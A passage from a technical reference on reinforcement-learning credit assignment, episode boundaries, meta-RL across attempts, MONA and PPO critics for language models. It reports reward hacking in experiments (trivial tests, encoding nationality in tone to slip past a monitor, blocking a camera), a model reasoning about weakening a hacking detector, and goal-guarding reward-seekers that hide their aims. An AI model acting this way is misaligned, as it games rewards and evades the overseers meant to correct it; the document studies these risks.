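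The method in the third row would ordinarily count as a bug, but it assigns credit more reliably than the correct method. Its critic trains on the opening observation of every session, which includes the memory file, so it can learn directly that sessions with good notes go better. In the last row, if the delay is short, PPO can credit the note even when the critic's input doesn't include it, as with the uninformed critic in the past-self game.

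A developer who doesn't want PPO to reward work left for later runs can set "terminated" at the end of each session and use that flag in both the critic's target and the actor's advantage. This reintroduces the error that Pardo and colleagues warned about, because it assigns zero future value to a session that only ran out of time. Including the remaining time in the agent's and critic's inputs reduces that error. Alternatively, the developer can restore the repository and delete the memory file between sessions. Nothing then carries over to later runs, so the code can bootstrap from the final observation as usual.

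## Training that rewards several episodes together

Some developers want an agent to spend part of its first attempt at a task finding out how the task works, even if this lowers its reward on that attempt, and to use what it learned on later attempts. Training that stops counting reward at the end of each attempt gives the agent no reason to accept the lower reward. Meta-reinforcement learning gives it a reason by letting it remember earlier attempts and adding up reward over all the attempts.

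### RL² and the trial

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, worked out an early version for small problems. They define a trial as a series of n episodes in the same environment. Training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws an environment at random, such as a maze with a new layout, and clears the agent's memory.
2. The agent plays an episode. At each step it receives the new state, its last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
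3. The next episode begins from a fresh starting state in the same environment, and the agent keeps its memory.
4. After n episodes the trial ends. Using a batch of such trials, the algorithm changes the network's weights to increase the discounted reward over a whole trial.

The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a set of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next. The weights stay fixed during a trial, so whatever the agent learns about a particular maze has to be in the memory. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in memory as fast adaptation.

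For two episodes, the gradient of the combined return contains a term that REINFORCE omits, E[G(2)S(1)], which credits actions in the first episode with reward from the second. Training on whole trials includes this term. It would be zero if nothing carried over between episodes, but here the agent's memory persists when its position resets, so an action in the first episode can store something useful for the second.

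Duan and colleagues trained the network with trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor, using a recurrent critic and GAE. They don't say how GAE treated the ends of episodes within a trial, but their objective implies that only the end of the trial should cut off credit. The critic's estimate and GAE's running sum would then both continue from one episode into the next. A missing reset flag caused the same effect by mistake, but here it is intended.

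In some of these experiments, nearly all the credit must have come through the critic. Duan and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.3 for their simplest problems, so an action gets direct credit for less than 3% of a reward that comes three steps later. The critic has to supply the rest by assigning a higher value to a memory that contains useful information. For mazes they set λ to 0.99, so an action gets direct credit for 37% of a reward that comes 50 steps later, out of the 61% that γ allows.

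### Bandits and mazes

The simplest problems were multi-armed bandits. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. Every pull is an episode, and a trial lasts 10, 100 or 500 pulls. A pull can help later ones only by providing information, so the bandit is a clean test of credit assignment across episodes.

Suppose the same agent kept its memory but got credit only for the present pull. With enough training, it would learn to choose whichever arm had the highest expected payout given the record so far. Duan and colleagues included this strategy, called Greedy, among their comparisons. They also included the Gittins index, which is optimal for an endless, discounted version of the problem. With 50 arms, the average total rewards were:

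| Pulls per trial | Random | Greedy | RL² | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

The advantage over Greedy grows with the length of the trial because the agent has more time to use what it learns. In the longest trials, RL² fell well short of the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, since the same network matched the index when trained to imitate it. The discount factor may also have contributed, since at 0.99 a reward 300 pulls away counts for 5% of its value.

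In the maze experiment, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 per step. Each trial had two episodes with the same layout and target. In the best training run, successful searches averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In larger mazes than the agent had trained on, the averages were 180 and 152 steps. Results varied greatly between runs, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was.

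The maze result is weaker evidence of credit across episodes. Finding the target already earned a reward in the first episode, and remembering its location raised the reward in the second. Training that cut off credit after each episode could teach both habits, provided the agent kept its memory between episodes. Credit from later episodes is needed only when the agent has to give up reward in the current one.

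### Language models with several attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language-model agents with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state, and stops if it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong. Its earlier attempts and reflections stay in its context, the text it reads before acting. This context replaces the recurrent memory.

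LaMer discounts rewards step by step within an attempt and uses a separate discount between attempts. It adds the return of each later attempt, multiplied by 0.6 for every attempt further on. A success earns 10, so if the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the third attempt's actions get credit of about 10, the second's about 6 and the first's about 3.6. The reflections get credit from the attempts that follow them.

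The default version has no critic. It uses GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that judges actions by comparing attempts within a group, though Jiang and colleagues note that PPO would also work. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), MineSweeper and a simulated online shop. For ordinary training they used the same number of attempts per update but treated each as independent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts:

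| Task | PPO, single attempts (critic) | GiGPO, single attempts (no critic) | LaMer, up to three attempts (no critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.5 / 15.4 / 16.8 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 29.7 / 34.2 / 35.5 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 53.1 / 54.5 / 54.9 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

On MineSweeper, LaMer's agent did 8 points worse than GiGPO's on the first attempt but finished 19 points ahead. On Webshop, it started 6 points behind and finished 14 ahead. Assigning credit across attempts should produce this kind of early loss and later gain.

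The two objectives rank the same MineSweeper agents differently. Without the step discount, LaMer's agent earns an average reward of 4.4 from first attempts, 1.3 from second attempts and 0.3 from third attempts, or 6.0 in all, while GiGPO's agent earns 5.4. If only first attempts counted, GiGPO's agent would be better, by 5.2 to 4.4. LaMer's agent ranks higher once the discount factor between attempts exceeds about 0.36.

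LaMer doesn't always do worse on the first attempt. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with a Llama model, it was ahead on the first attempt, at 47.7% against 39.1%. A higher discount factor helped only on some tasks. MineSweeper benefited from a value of 0.9, but 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used a simpler method, with no critic, no discount between episodes and no instruction to reflect. They scored each run of three episodes by its number of successes, and GRPO gave every action in the run the same advantage. A win in the third episode therefore reinforced moves in the first at full strength. (A win in the first also reinforced moves in the third, but that effect averages out.)

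They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and blackjack, then tested it on two games it hadn't seen. By the third episode, it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind puzzles. A model they trained on the same games with single-episode rewards solved 45% and 21%, and the original model solved 22% and 27%.

Other designs change how much the early attempts count. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes scoring an agent on its total over the first k attempts from giving it k unscored attempts and scoring only the next. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) allow either in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*. Their agents answer a question using a search engine, reflect, and answer again without learning whether they were right. By default, each attempt gets credit for its own reward and all later ones at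 full weight. The designers can also drop the rewards of the early attempts, so that the agent explores only to improve later answers. Xiao and colleagues' critic-free method did better than PPO with the same attempt-by-attempt rewards.

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards each attempt for its improvement over the one before. These improvements add up to the last attempt's reward, so Yang and colleagues conclude that their agent has no incentive to do well on the first two of three attempts. That would be exactly true without a discount, but they use a discount factor of 0.6 between attempts, so the first attempt's own reward keeps a weight of 0.4 in the credit its actions receive.

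### Credit or memory?

Most of these comparisons change two things at once. Training on several attempts gives a model practice in using what it remembers, and it also credits actions in early attempts with rewards from later ones. Only the second change is relevant to whether training is myopic across episodes.

Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the GiGPO agent access to its earlier attempts and reflections during testing, although it had never trained with that memory. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 55.1% to 60.4% on MineSweeper and fell slightly on Webshop, so it remained far behind LaMer.

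Yang and colleagues ran a closer test, keeping the sequence of attempts and the memory and changing only the return. Agents credited for each attempt separately still improved, but finished below those trained with MAGE's reward. The maze argument predicts this, since an agent can learn to use its notes without getting any credit for writing them.

The same experiments are less favorable to LaMer's way of summing rewards, which barely helped on Webshop. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, LaMer scored 70.3% on Webshop, compared with 79.7% for GiGPO, and was also slightly behind on Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer ahead on both. Summing reward over several attempts changes what training reinforces, but it doesn't reliably produce a better agent.

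The effect on exploration may also be modest. Lin and colleagues counted how many new states an agent visited in its second episode after failing the first. The average was 4.7 with multi-episode rewards, 4.1 with single-episode rewards and 1.6 before training.

### The return sets the horizon

An agent can remember its earlier attempts even if training gives those attempts no credit for helping later ones. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on maths and science problems with a variant of GRPO. When an answer is wrong, the model tries again with the failed answer in its context. Each attempt gets credit only for its own reward.

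Dao and colleagues derive this rule from the goal of minimizing the expected number of failures before the first success, which does span attempts. The gradient of that goal would generally credit a failed attempt for making the next one more likely to succeed. They remove this credit by assuming that a failure affects later chances only through the fact that it was wrong, an assumption they acknowledge is too strong. They wanted better first answers and didn't want to reinforce the failures that came before a success. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 13.7% on its first attempt with their method, compared with 11.5% with ordinary GRPO.

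Critics don't settle the matter either. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes the standard critic for language agents, whose estimate stops at the end of each episode because of the factor 1 − d. *METTA* (2026) trains agents with PPO, which also has a critic, over full trials of several episodes. All four combinations therefore exist:

| | Credit stops after each attempt | Credit spans several attempts |
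|---|---|---|
| No critic | Dao and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues |
| Critic | The standard method in *From Outcomes to Steps* | Duan and colleagues; *METTA* |

The methods in the left column are myopic across attempts and those in the right column aren't. What separates them is the span of the return. A critic can carry credit over long delays with less noise, as in the bandit experiments, but it estimates whatever return its designers define. If they cut both the sum of rewards and the bootstrap at the end of each attempt, an actor-critic is as myopic as REINFORCE. (Population-based training is a separate matter, because it can lengthen the horizon without any change to the return.)

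Most of these papers use "episode" to mean a single attempt, but it can also mean the stretch of interaction whose rewards count together, which here is the whole trial. LaMer's training gives an action credit for later attempts in the same trial but not for what happens on the next task, so it is myopic across trials only.

The delivery robot could train in the same way. Suppose its designers use REINFORCE on the total reward from each five-day stretch, and the robot knows which day of the stretch it is. It learns to plug in on the first four nights but not on the fifth, because the benefit would come the next day, outside the total. Its training is myopic across episodes if an episode is five days, but not if it is one day. Carlsmith's incentivized episode is the five-day stretch, even if the designers call each day an episode.

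## Myopia within the episode, by design: MONA and the confusion of terms

Adding up reward over several attempts gives an agent a reason to give up reward in early attempts to earn more in later ones. Some safety researchers want to remove this incentive even within a single task, because an agent can use its early steps to make cheating easier later. *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes training each step only on its own reward and an overseer's opinion of it.

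MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behavior that its designers would reject if they understood it. A hack is "multi-step" if it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Such hacks are hard to catch because each step can look harmless, and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

### One step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the discounted rewards that follow. MONA keeps the action's own reward but replaces the later ones with a score from the overseer:

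r(t) + approval(t)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on human judgments, or another AI system, but it has to judge the action without observing its results. An agent can still learn a long plan this way if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

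To do this with a policy gradient, Farquhar and colleagues collect whole episodes as usual, cut them into single-step sub-episodes, add the approval to each reward, and run the ordinary update. In PPO's formulas, every step then counts as a true end, so d is always 1 and the advantage shrinks to

A(t) = r(t) + approval(t) − V(s(t))

The critic is only a baseline here, and no later reward reaches the action.

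### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to make multi-step hacking possible. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had two steps per episode. In those two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward counted towards the first step.

In the coding environment, the model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes a program. A fixed language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it has no instructions about how much of the problem the tests should cover. The program's main score is the share of those tests that it passes.

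After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The prompt told the model it was a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

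In the loan environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any hint of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

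The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, with almost no penalties from the monitor. They had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use that tone in the decision. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, performance fell sharply for the ordinary agents but not for the MONA agents, so nationality was driving the ordinary agents' decisions. The monitor's penalties may not be why the agents hid nationality in the tone, because an agent still did this in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

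The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers intend the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push in both.

The approval signal was the value function of a policy that delivers one box as intended. A detour to block the camera lowers this value slightly because it delays the delivery. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update also counts the extra unit of reward that comes later, whereas MONA's update at that step includes only the loss.

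The main Camera Dropbox experiments used value iteration, a method that computes values for every state in a table, but the researchers also ran PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

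These figures confirm the results of the original runs, but they aren't an independent replication. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always hacked, and the agent learned the intended behavior about as quickly as one trained from scratch. MONA can therefore succeed even when the agent has already discovered the hack.

### How a critic could undo the method

The language-model agents in these experiments trained alongside a critic, a second language model that estimated value. MONA works with a critic as long as the update doesn't use the critic's estimate of the next state's value. If a programmer cuts episodes into single steps but marks each cut as a time limit instead of a true end, code that follows the standard advice for time limits will add the discounted estimate, γV(s′), to each step's reward.

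The coding environment shows what would follow. The numbers here are invented for illustration, with γ at 1. Thorough tests earn 0.09 and lead to a program that scores 0.70, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and lead to one that scores 1.00:

| What the update counts for the test-writing step | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONA: the step's own reward | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary training: both rewards | 0.79 | 1.08 |
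| Single steps, plus the critic's estimate of the next state | 0.79 | 1.08 |

The last two rows match because the prompt for the second step contains the tests, so an accurate critic can learn that trivial tests precede perfect scores. Training the critic on single-step rewards wouldn't help, since the program's score is the immediate reward of the second step. Setting GAE's λ to 0 wouldn't help either, because it removes later observed rewards from the advantage but keeps γV(s′). Setting γ to 0, or marking every step as terminal, removes both.

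Farquhar and colleagues ran a related experiment on loans, though they didn't test this error itself. They had a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval. Hacking returned, as the agent learned to adjust the tone of its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions tracked nationality, even though that model had never been trained to cooperate with it. A critic that learns from later rewards would supply much the same information as this approval.

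A theorem in the MONA paper shows that if the approval equals the optimal policy's value function for the task's reward, MONA finds an optimal policy. The paper presents this as evidence that MONA can perform well when the overseer is good enough. But when the reward can be hacked, the optimal policy is to hack it, and replacing approval with a perfectly accurate critic would teach the agent to do so. MONA protects against this because its approval is a forecast that isn't fitted to outcomes.

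Overseers can nearly make that mistake even without a critic. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. At the safe end, overseers ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other end, they let the agent finish, observe the reward and work backwards from it to decide how much to approve the action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

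### Limits and follow-up work

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, discussed why the agent in the coding experiment didn't write trivial tests. If tests earned reward only for being correct, ten trivial tests would score as well as ten thorough ones, so MONA would give the agent no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Lindner replied that the agent wasn't inclined to write trivial tests to begin with, and that the language model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores despite its instructions. His team hadn't run a version that scored correctness alone. MONA removes the reward for preparing a hack, but whether the agent avoids the preparation depends on what the overseer scores highly and on the agent's existing tendencies.

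MONA also does nothing about hacks that fit inside one step. For example, some programs in the experiments recognized each test and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, provided each step is small enough for an overseer to judge.

Filan raised a further objection, which Richard Ngo published in 2020. An overseer deciding whether to approve the first paragraph of a book imagines the rest. If the finished book would be propaganda that the overseer mistakes for good writing, the approval rewards the agent for starting it. A long plan can then earn approval on its first step without any later reward. This is consistent with Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of incentives, which shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards but does have an incentive to influence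 the approval it receives now.

MONA also limits performance, because an agent won't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer can't tell that it is brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top Go players first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. A compromise is to optimize over several steps instead of one. In Camera Dropbox, this helped the agent complete the task when the approval was noisy, but longer horizons also made hacking more likely.

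A fourth environment gave no useful comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of coordinating, including coded bids, but settled on competitive bidding under both methods.

All the Camera Dropbox results above rely on approval from a policy that already solves the task. Heath replaced this approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that rarely completes anything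 has little chance to hack. The classifiers also had to learn what hacking looks like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize the hack.

### Two faulty inferences

Ordinary PPO is far-sighted within an episode and, if the boundaries between episodes are clean, myopic across episodes. MONA is myopic both within and across episodes. Calling both methods "myopic" without specifying the sense can lead to two mistakes.

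PPO's critic estimates future reward only as far ahead as its training target and bootstrapping allow, so having a critic does not mean that PPO must plan across episodes. In Camera Dropbox, that limit is the end of the episode, which lasts at most 50 steps. Credit can travel further if something persists between episodes, the critic can detect it, and the code bootstraps across the boundary, but whether these conditions hold depends on the setup. The critic scores states during training and plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so any planning has to be in the actor.

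Myopia across episodes doesn't limit plans within an episode, so it would be the opposite mistake to conclude that policy gradients won't teach long plans. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera first and collect the reward later. Its γ was 1, so a reward 40 steps away counted in full. If an episode is a week-long software project, a policy gradient can reinforce a plan that takes a week.

Even training that is myopic in both senses can teach behavior that benefits later episodes. Suppose MONA trains the delivery robot, and the overseer knows that a flat battery will spoil the next day's work. If the approval for plugging in exceeds the 1 unit the robot loses by doing so, the robot learns to plug in every evening. The overseer's foresight affects the update through the approval, without the next day's reward entering it. Preparing for the next day is therefore not proof that training assigns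 credit across episodes.

*Scheming AIs* helps here by distinguishing intuitive from incentivized episodes, which separates the name of an episode from its effect. In MONA, the intuitive episode is a whole coding problem and the incentivized one is a single step. In the past-self game, population-based training made the incentivized episode longer than the intuitive one.

Carlsmith advises looking at the details of how training works before deciding how far its incentives reach. For example, someone who knew the model, prompts, rewards and number of steps in the coding environment could not have told ordinary training from MONA, because the two differed only in the code that processed the episodes before the update.

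### What the trained model cares about

Training rewards behavior, and models with different motives can behave the same way. One coding agent might fix a bug to earn reward now, and another because it expects good work to bring later copies of itself more reward. As long as the two act alike, they earn the same reward, so reward gives neither an advantage. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that their method, MONA, removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but that a model that acquired a certain character elsewhere might pursue them anyway.

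A 2026 forum post applies this to models that pursue reward for its own sake. An "on-episode" reward-seeker cares only about reward in the current episode, while a "beyond-episode" one also cares about reward for other copies of the model or in later episodes. The post treats the second kind as much more dangerous, because its copies have a reason to cooperate and to hide their aims so that developers keep using them.

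A model could acquire the broader motive before reinforcement learning begins. The text it learns from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and developers often train all copies to have the same character. When such a model starts to pursue reward, it may regard every copy as itself and want reward for all of them. The post offers one piece of evidence, which it calls weak. When asked to write a prompt for detecting reward hacking, a model deliberately trained to hack rewards reasoned about how to subtly weaken the prompt, even though nobody would use the detector in that episode.

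Reinforcement learning works against this motive only when acting on it lowers reward. For example, developers might train a model to confess in one episode to any cheating in an earlier one. A model that wants to keep the cheat available for future episodes will stay silent and lose the reward for confessing. Similar conflicts arise when copies of a model share a codebase but each earns reward only for its own part of the work. If episodes never interact, such conflicts may be rare, and the motive can survive.

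The two remedies for the coding agent that leaves notes for its next run affect its motives differently. If the code marks a true end to each session, training discourages the agent from writing notes out of concern for later sessions. If the developer deletes the notes instead, an agent that knows this has no reason to write any, so training doesn't penalize its concern for later sessions.

A beyond-episode reward-seeker might also protect its motive by behaving in training exactly as an on-episode one would, a strategy known as goal-guarding. For models in the near future, the post tentatively divides reward-seekers as follows:

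| Type of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |

One author judges the on-episode reward-seeker more likely than the type with a broader motive, partly because near-future models probably won't be good at goal-guarding, and partly because their sense of self seems easy to change. The two motives differ only in whose reward counts, so a small update could turn one into the other. For the same reason, an on-episode reward-seeker could drift towards the broader motive after training, for instance through notes that copies leave for one another. These judgments cover only models that already pursue reward.

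Carlsmith considers a wider range of goals and also thinks that the timing of a model's development matters. Before a model understands that it is in training, training penalizes any long-term goal that leads it to give up reward in the current episode. Once it understands, it can perform well in training to serve that same goal, and the penalty largely disappears. He put the chance that a capable, goal-directed model would perform well in training as a way to gain power at about 25%, assuming standard training methods and varied, long tasks. He also suggested that training on shorter tasks could reduce the risk.

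## PPO in language-model training: what the critic does in practice

A critic can pass credit from one episode back to another only if something persists between them. When developers train a language model with PPO, usually nothing persists, because each response is a complete episode and the next prompt does not depend on it. The critic instead helps divide credit among the words of a single response.

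### One response, one episode

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to treat text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem. Each action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, so an action only adds a token to the state. The reward is 0 until the model stops, when a checking program or a reward model (a network trained for this purpose) scores the whole response. Kazemnejad and colleagues cut off any response longer than 1,024 tokens and gave the reward at the last token they kept, so they treated the cutoff as a true end of the episode even when the response was unfinished.

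OpenAI used the same arrangement for InstructGPT, its 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an environment that presents a prompt, scores the response and ends the episode. Training also applied a small penalty at each token for departing from the model's behavior before reinforcement learning. The critic began as a copy of the reward model.

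For two consecutive responses, REINFORCE leaves out the gradient term E[G(2)S(1)]. In this kind of training that term is zero, because the trainer draws prompts at random and the second reward doesn't depend on the first response. Myopia across episodes therefore doesn't reduce the reward the model earns.

Some recipes choose later prompts based on the model's earlier answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 1,100 steps, then for another 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. *S3AC* (2026) selects prompts using the model's past success rate and the critic's estimates. The selection of prompts is therefore a form of persistent state, but PPO gives the model no credit for influencing it, because the advantage formula stops at the end of each response. A model that failed a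 problem on purpose to see it again would lose the reward for that attempt and get no credit for the later one.

### Conversations, memories and shared files

Agents that use tools take many turns to finish a task. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an episode starts with a question and ends with a final answer that earns 0 or 1. In each turn between them, the model reasons, acts and receives an observation. If PPO trains on the whole episode, any credit the first turn gets for the final answer stays within that episode, however many turns it has.

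A conversation is different if the designers score each reply separately and treat it as an episode. The next prompt then contains the previous reply, so the critic's input carries over from one episode to the next. Only the cutoff at the end of each reply excludes later rewards from that reply's credit. For example, asking the user a clarifying question might lower the score of the present reply by 0.2 and raise the score of the next by 0.5. If the code treats the end of each reply as terminal, the net credit for asking is −0.2. If it instead bootstraps from the start of the next turn, the net credit is +0.3 with an accurate critic.

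Stored memory and code repositories can persist even between unrelated tasks, as with the coding agent that left notes for its next run. When several agents share a workspace at the same time, one agent's edits can also change the reward of another agent's episode while it is still in progress. PPO computes each episode's advantages from that episode's own rewards, so an agent gets no credit for helping another unless the designers pool the rewards. Other agents' edits may also raise or lower the critic's estimate for reasons unrelated to the agent's own action.

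The episode boundary is especially important here because developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 for language models. Rewards then don't lose weight with distance, so there is no gradual limit of the kind Demski called a soft episode boundary. If developers joined several responses into one return, a reward ten responses later would count in full.

Setting γ to 1 keeps training from favoring short answers over careful ones. With γ at 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token response and less than 0.01 at the start of a 5,000-token response. Hu and colleagues found that values of γ below 1 shortened responses and limited performance.

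### How the final reward reaches an early token

With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, GAE gives the final reward a direct weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.006, in the credit for a token 100 steps earlier. Nearly all of that token's credit therefore depends on whether the critic's estimate rises soon afterwards.

Suppose the critic can't distinguish a promising start from a hopeless one and gives the same estimate, c, at every position in a response. If the final reward is R, the advantage of a token k steps before the end is

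λᵏ(R − c)

When λ is below 1, a poor critic can make PPO nearly myopic within a response, even at γ = 1, because only the last few dozen tokens get much credit or blame. At λ = 1 this doesn't happen, because the reward reaches every token undiminished and the critic serves only as a baseline.

According to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the usual recipe for learning from human feedback set λ to 0.95, a value taken from work on video games and simulated robots, and initialized the critic from the reward model. Practice always varied, however. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing such methods cheaply, also initialized the critic from the reward model but set both λ and γ to 1.

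### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. When Yuan and colleagues applied the usual PPO setup to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its responses became much shorter and it performed worse. They traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

The first problem came from initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and tends to give unfinished ones low scores because they are unfinished. When it is used as a critic, its estimates therefore rise as the response gets longer, regardless of content. The advantage formula counts each rise as credit, and the earliest tokens receive the most. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking responses to this bias.

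The second fault was in the critic's training target, which standard PPO also computes with λ = 0.95. The final reward barely affects the target for an early token directly, so the critic learns mainly from its own estimates for later tokens, which may be wrong. Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* describes a similar problem in Q-learning, where errors in bootstrapped targets accumulate as tasks get longer.

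Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first freezes the actor and trains the critic on the actual outcomes of its responses. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's target throughout, with a separate λ for the actor. They tested it on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | λ for the actor | Score on AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
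| GRPO (no critic) | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%. The VC-PPO paper's headline gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, appears to compare runs with different token limits.

The drop at λ = 1 suggests that the repaired critic served as more than a baseline. Yuan and colleagues also claim that inserting an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation supports this only for the value estimate subtracted as a baseline, not for the later estimates that remain in the formula when λ is below 1.

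Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method. They made the actor's λ depend on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. They also made four changes unrelated to the critic's estimates, including a looser upper limit on clipping and extra training on correct answers. The full recipe scored about 60% on the 2024 AIME, and they then removed one change at a time:

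| Version | Score on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 60 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without one of the four other changes | 46 to 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The three largest losses all came from changes to the critic or to the actor's use of it. The recipe scored 10 points higher than DAPO, the critic-free method with the best earlier result (50%) on the same base model. But the recipe borrowed several techniques from DAPO and added others, so the lead doesn't measure the value of a critic alone.

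The length-dependent λ helps late tokens much more than early ones. In a 10,000-token response, a token 100 steps from the end now receives 82% of the final reward directly, instead of 0.6%. The first token receives only about e^(−20) of it directly, or two parts in a billion, whatever the response's length. By this reference's calculation, even a token in the middle receives less than a ten-thousandth. The opening of a long solution, where the model chooses its approach, therefore still gets almost all its credit through the critic.

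Hu and colleagues used ordinary PPO with λ and γ both set to 1 and did not pretrain the critic. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's critic-free model built on the same base, and needed about a tenth as many training steps. When they tried λ = 0.95, reward rose more slowly and response length became unstable.

These results seem to conflict, since λ = 1 was the worst setting for VC-PPO's actor but the better of the two settings that Hu and colleagues compared. The critic's quality may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the critic and varied only the actor's λ, holding the critic's target fixed. Hu and colleagues' critic started with a random output layer, and in ordinary PPO a lower λ also affects the critic's target. A lower λ makes the actor rely more on the critic's estimates, which should help only when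 they are good enough. This explanation remains untested, because the two teams also used different data and batch sizes.

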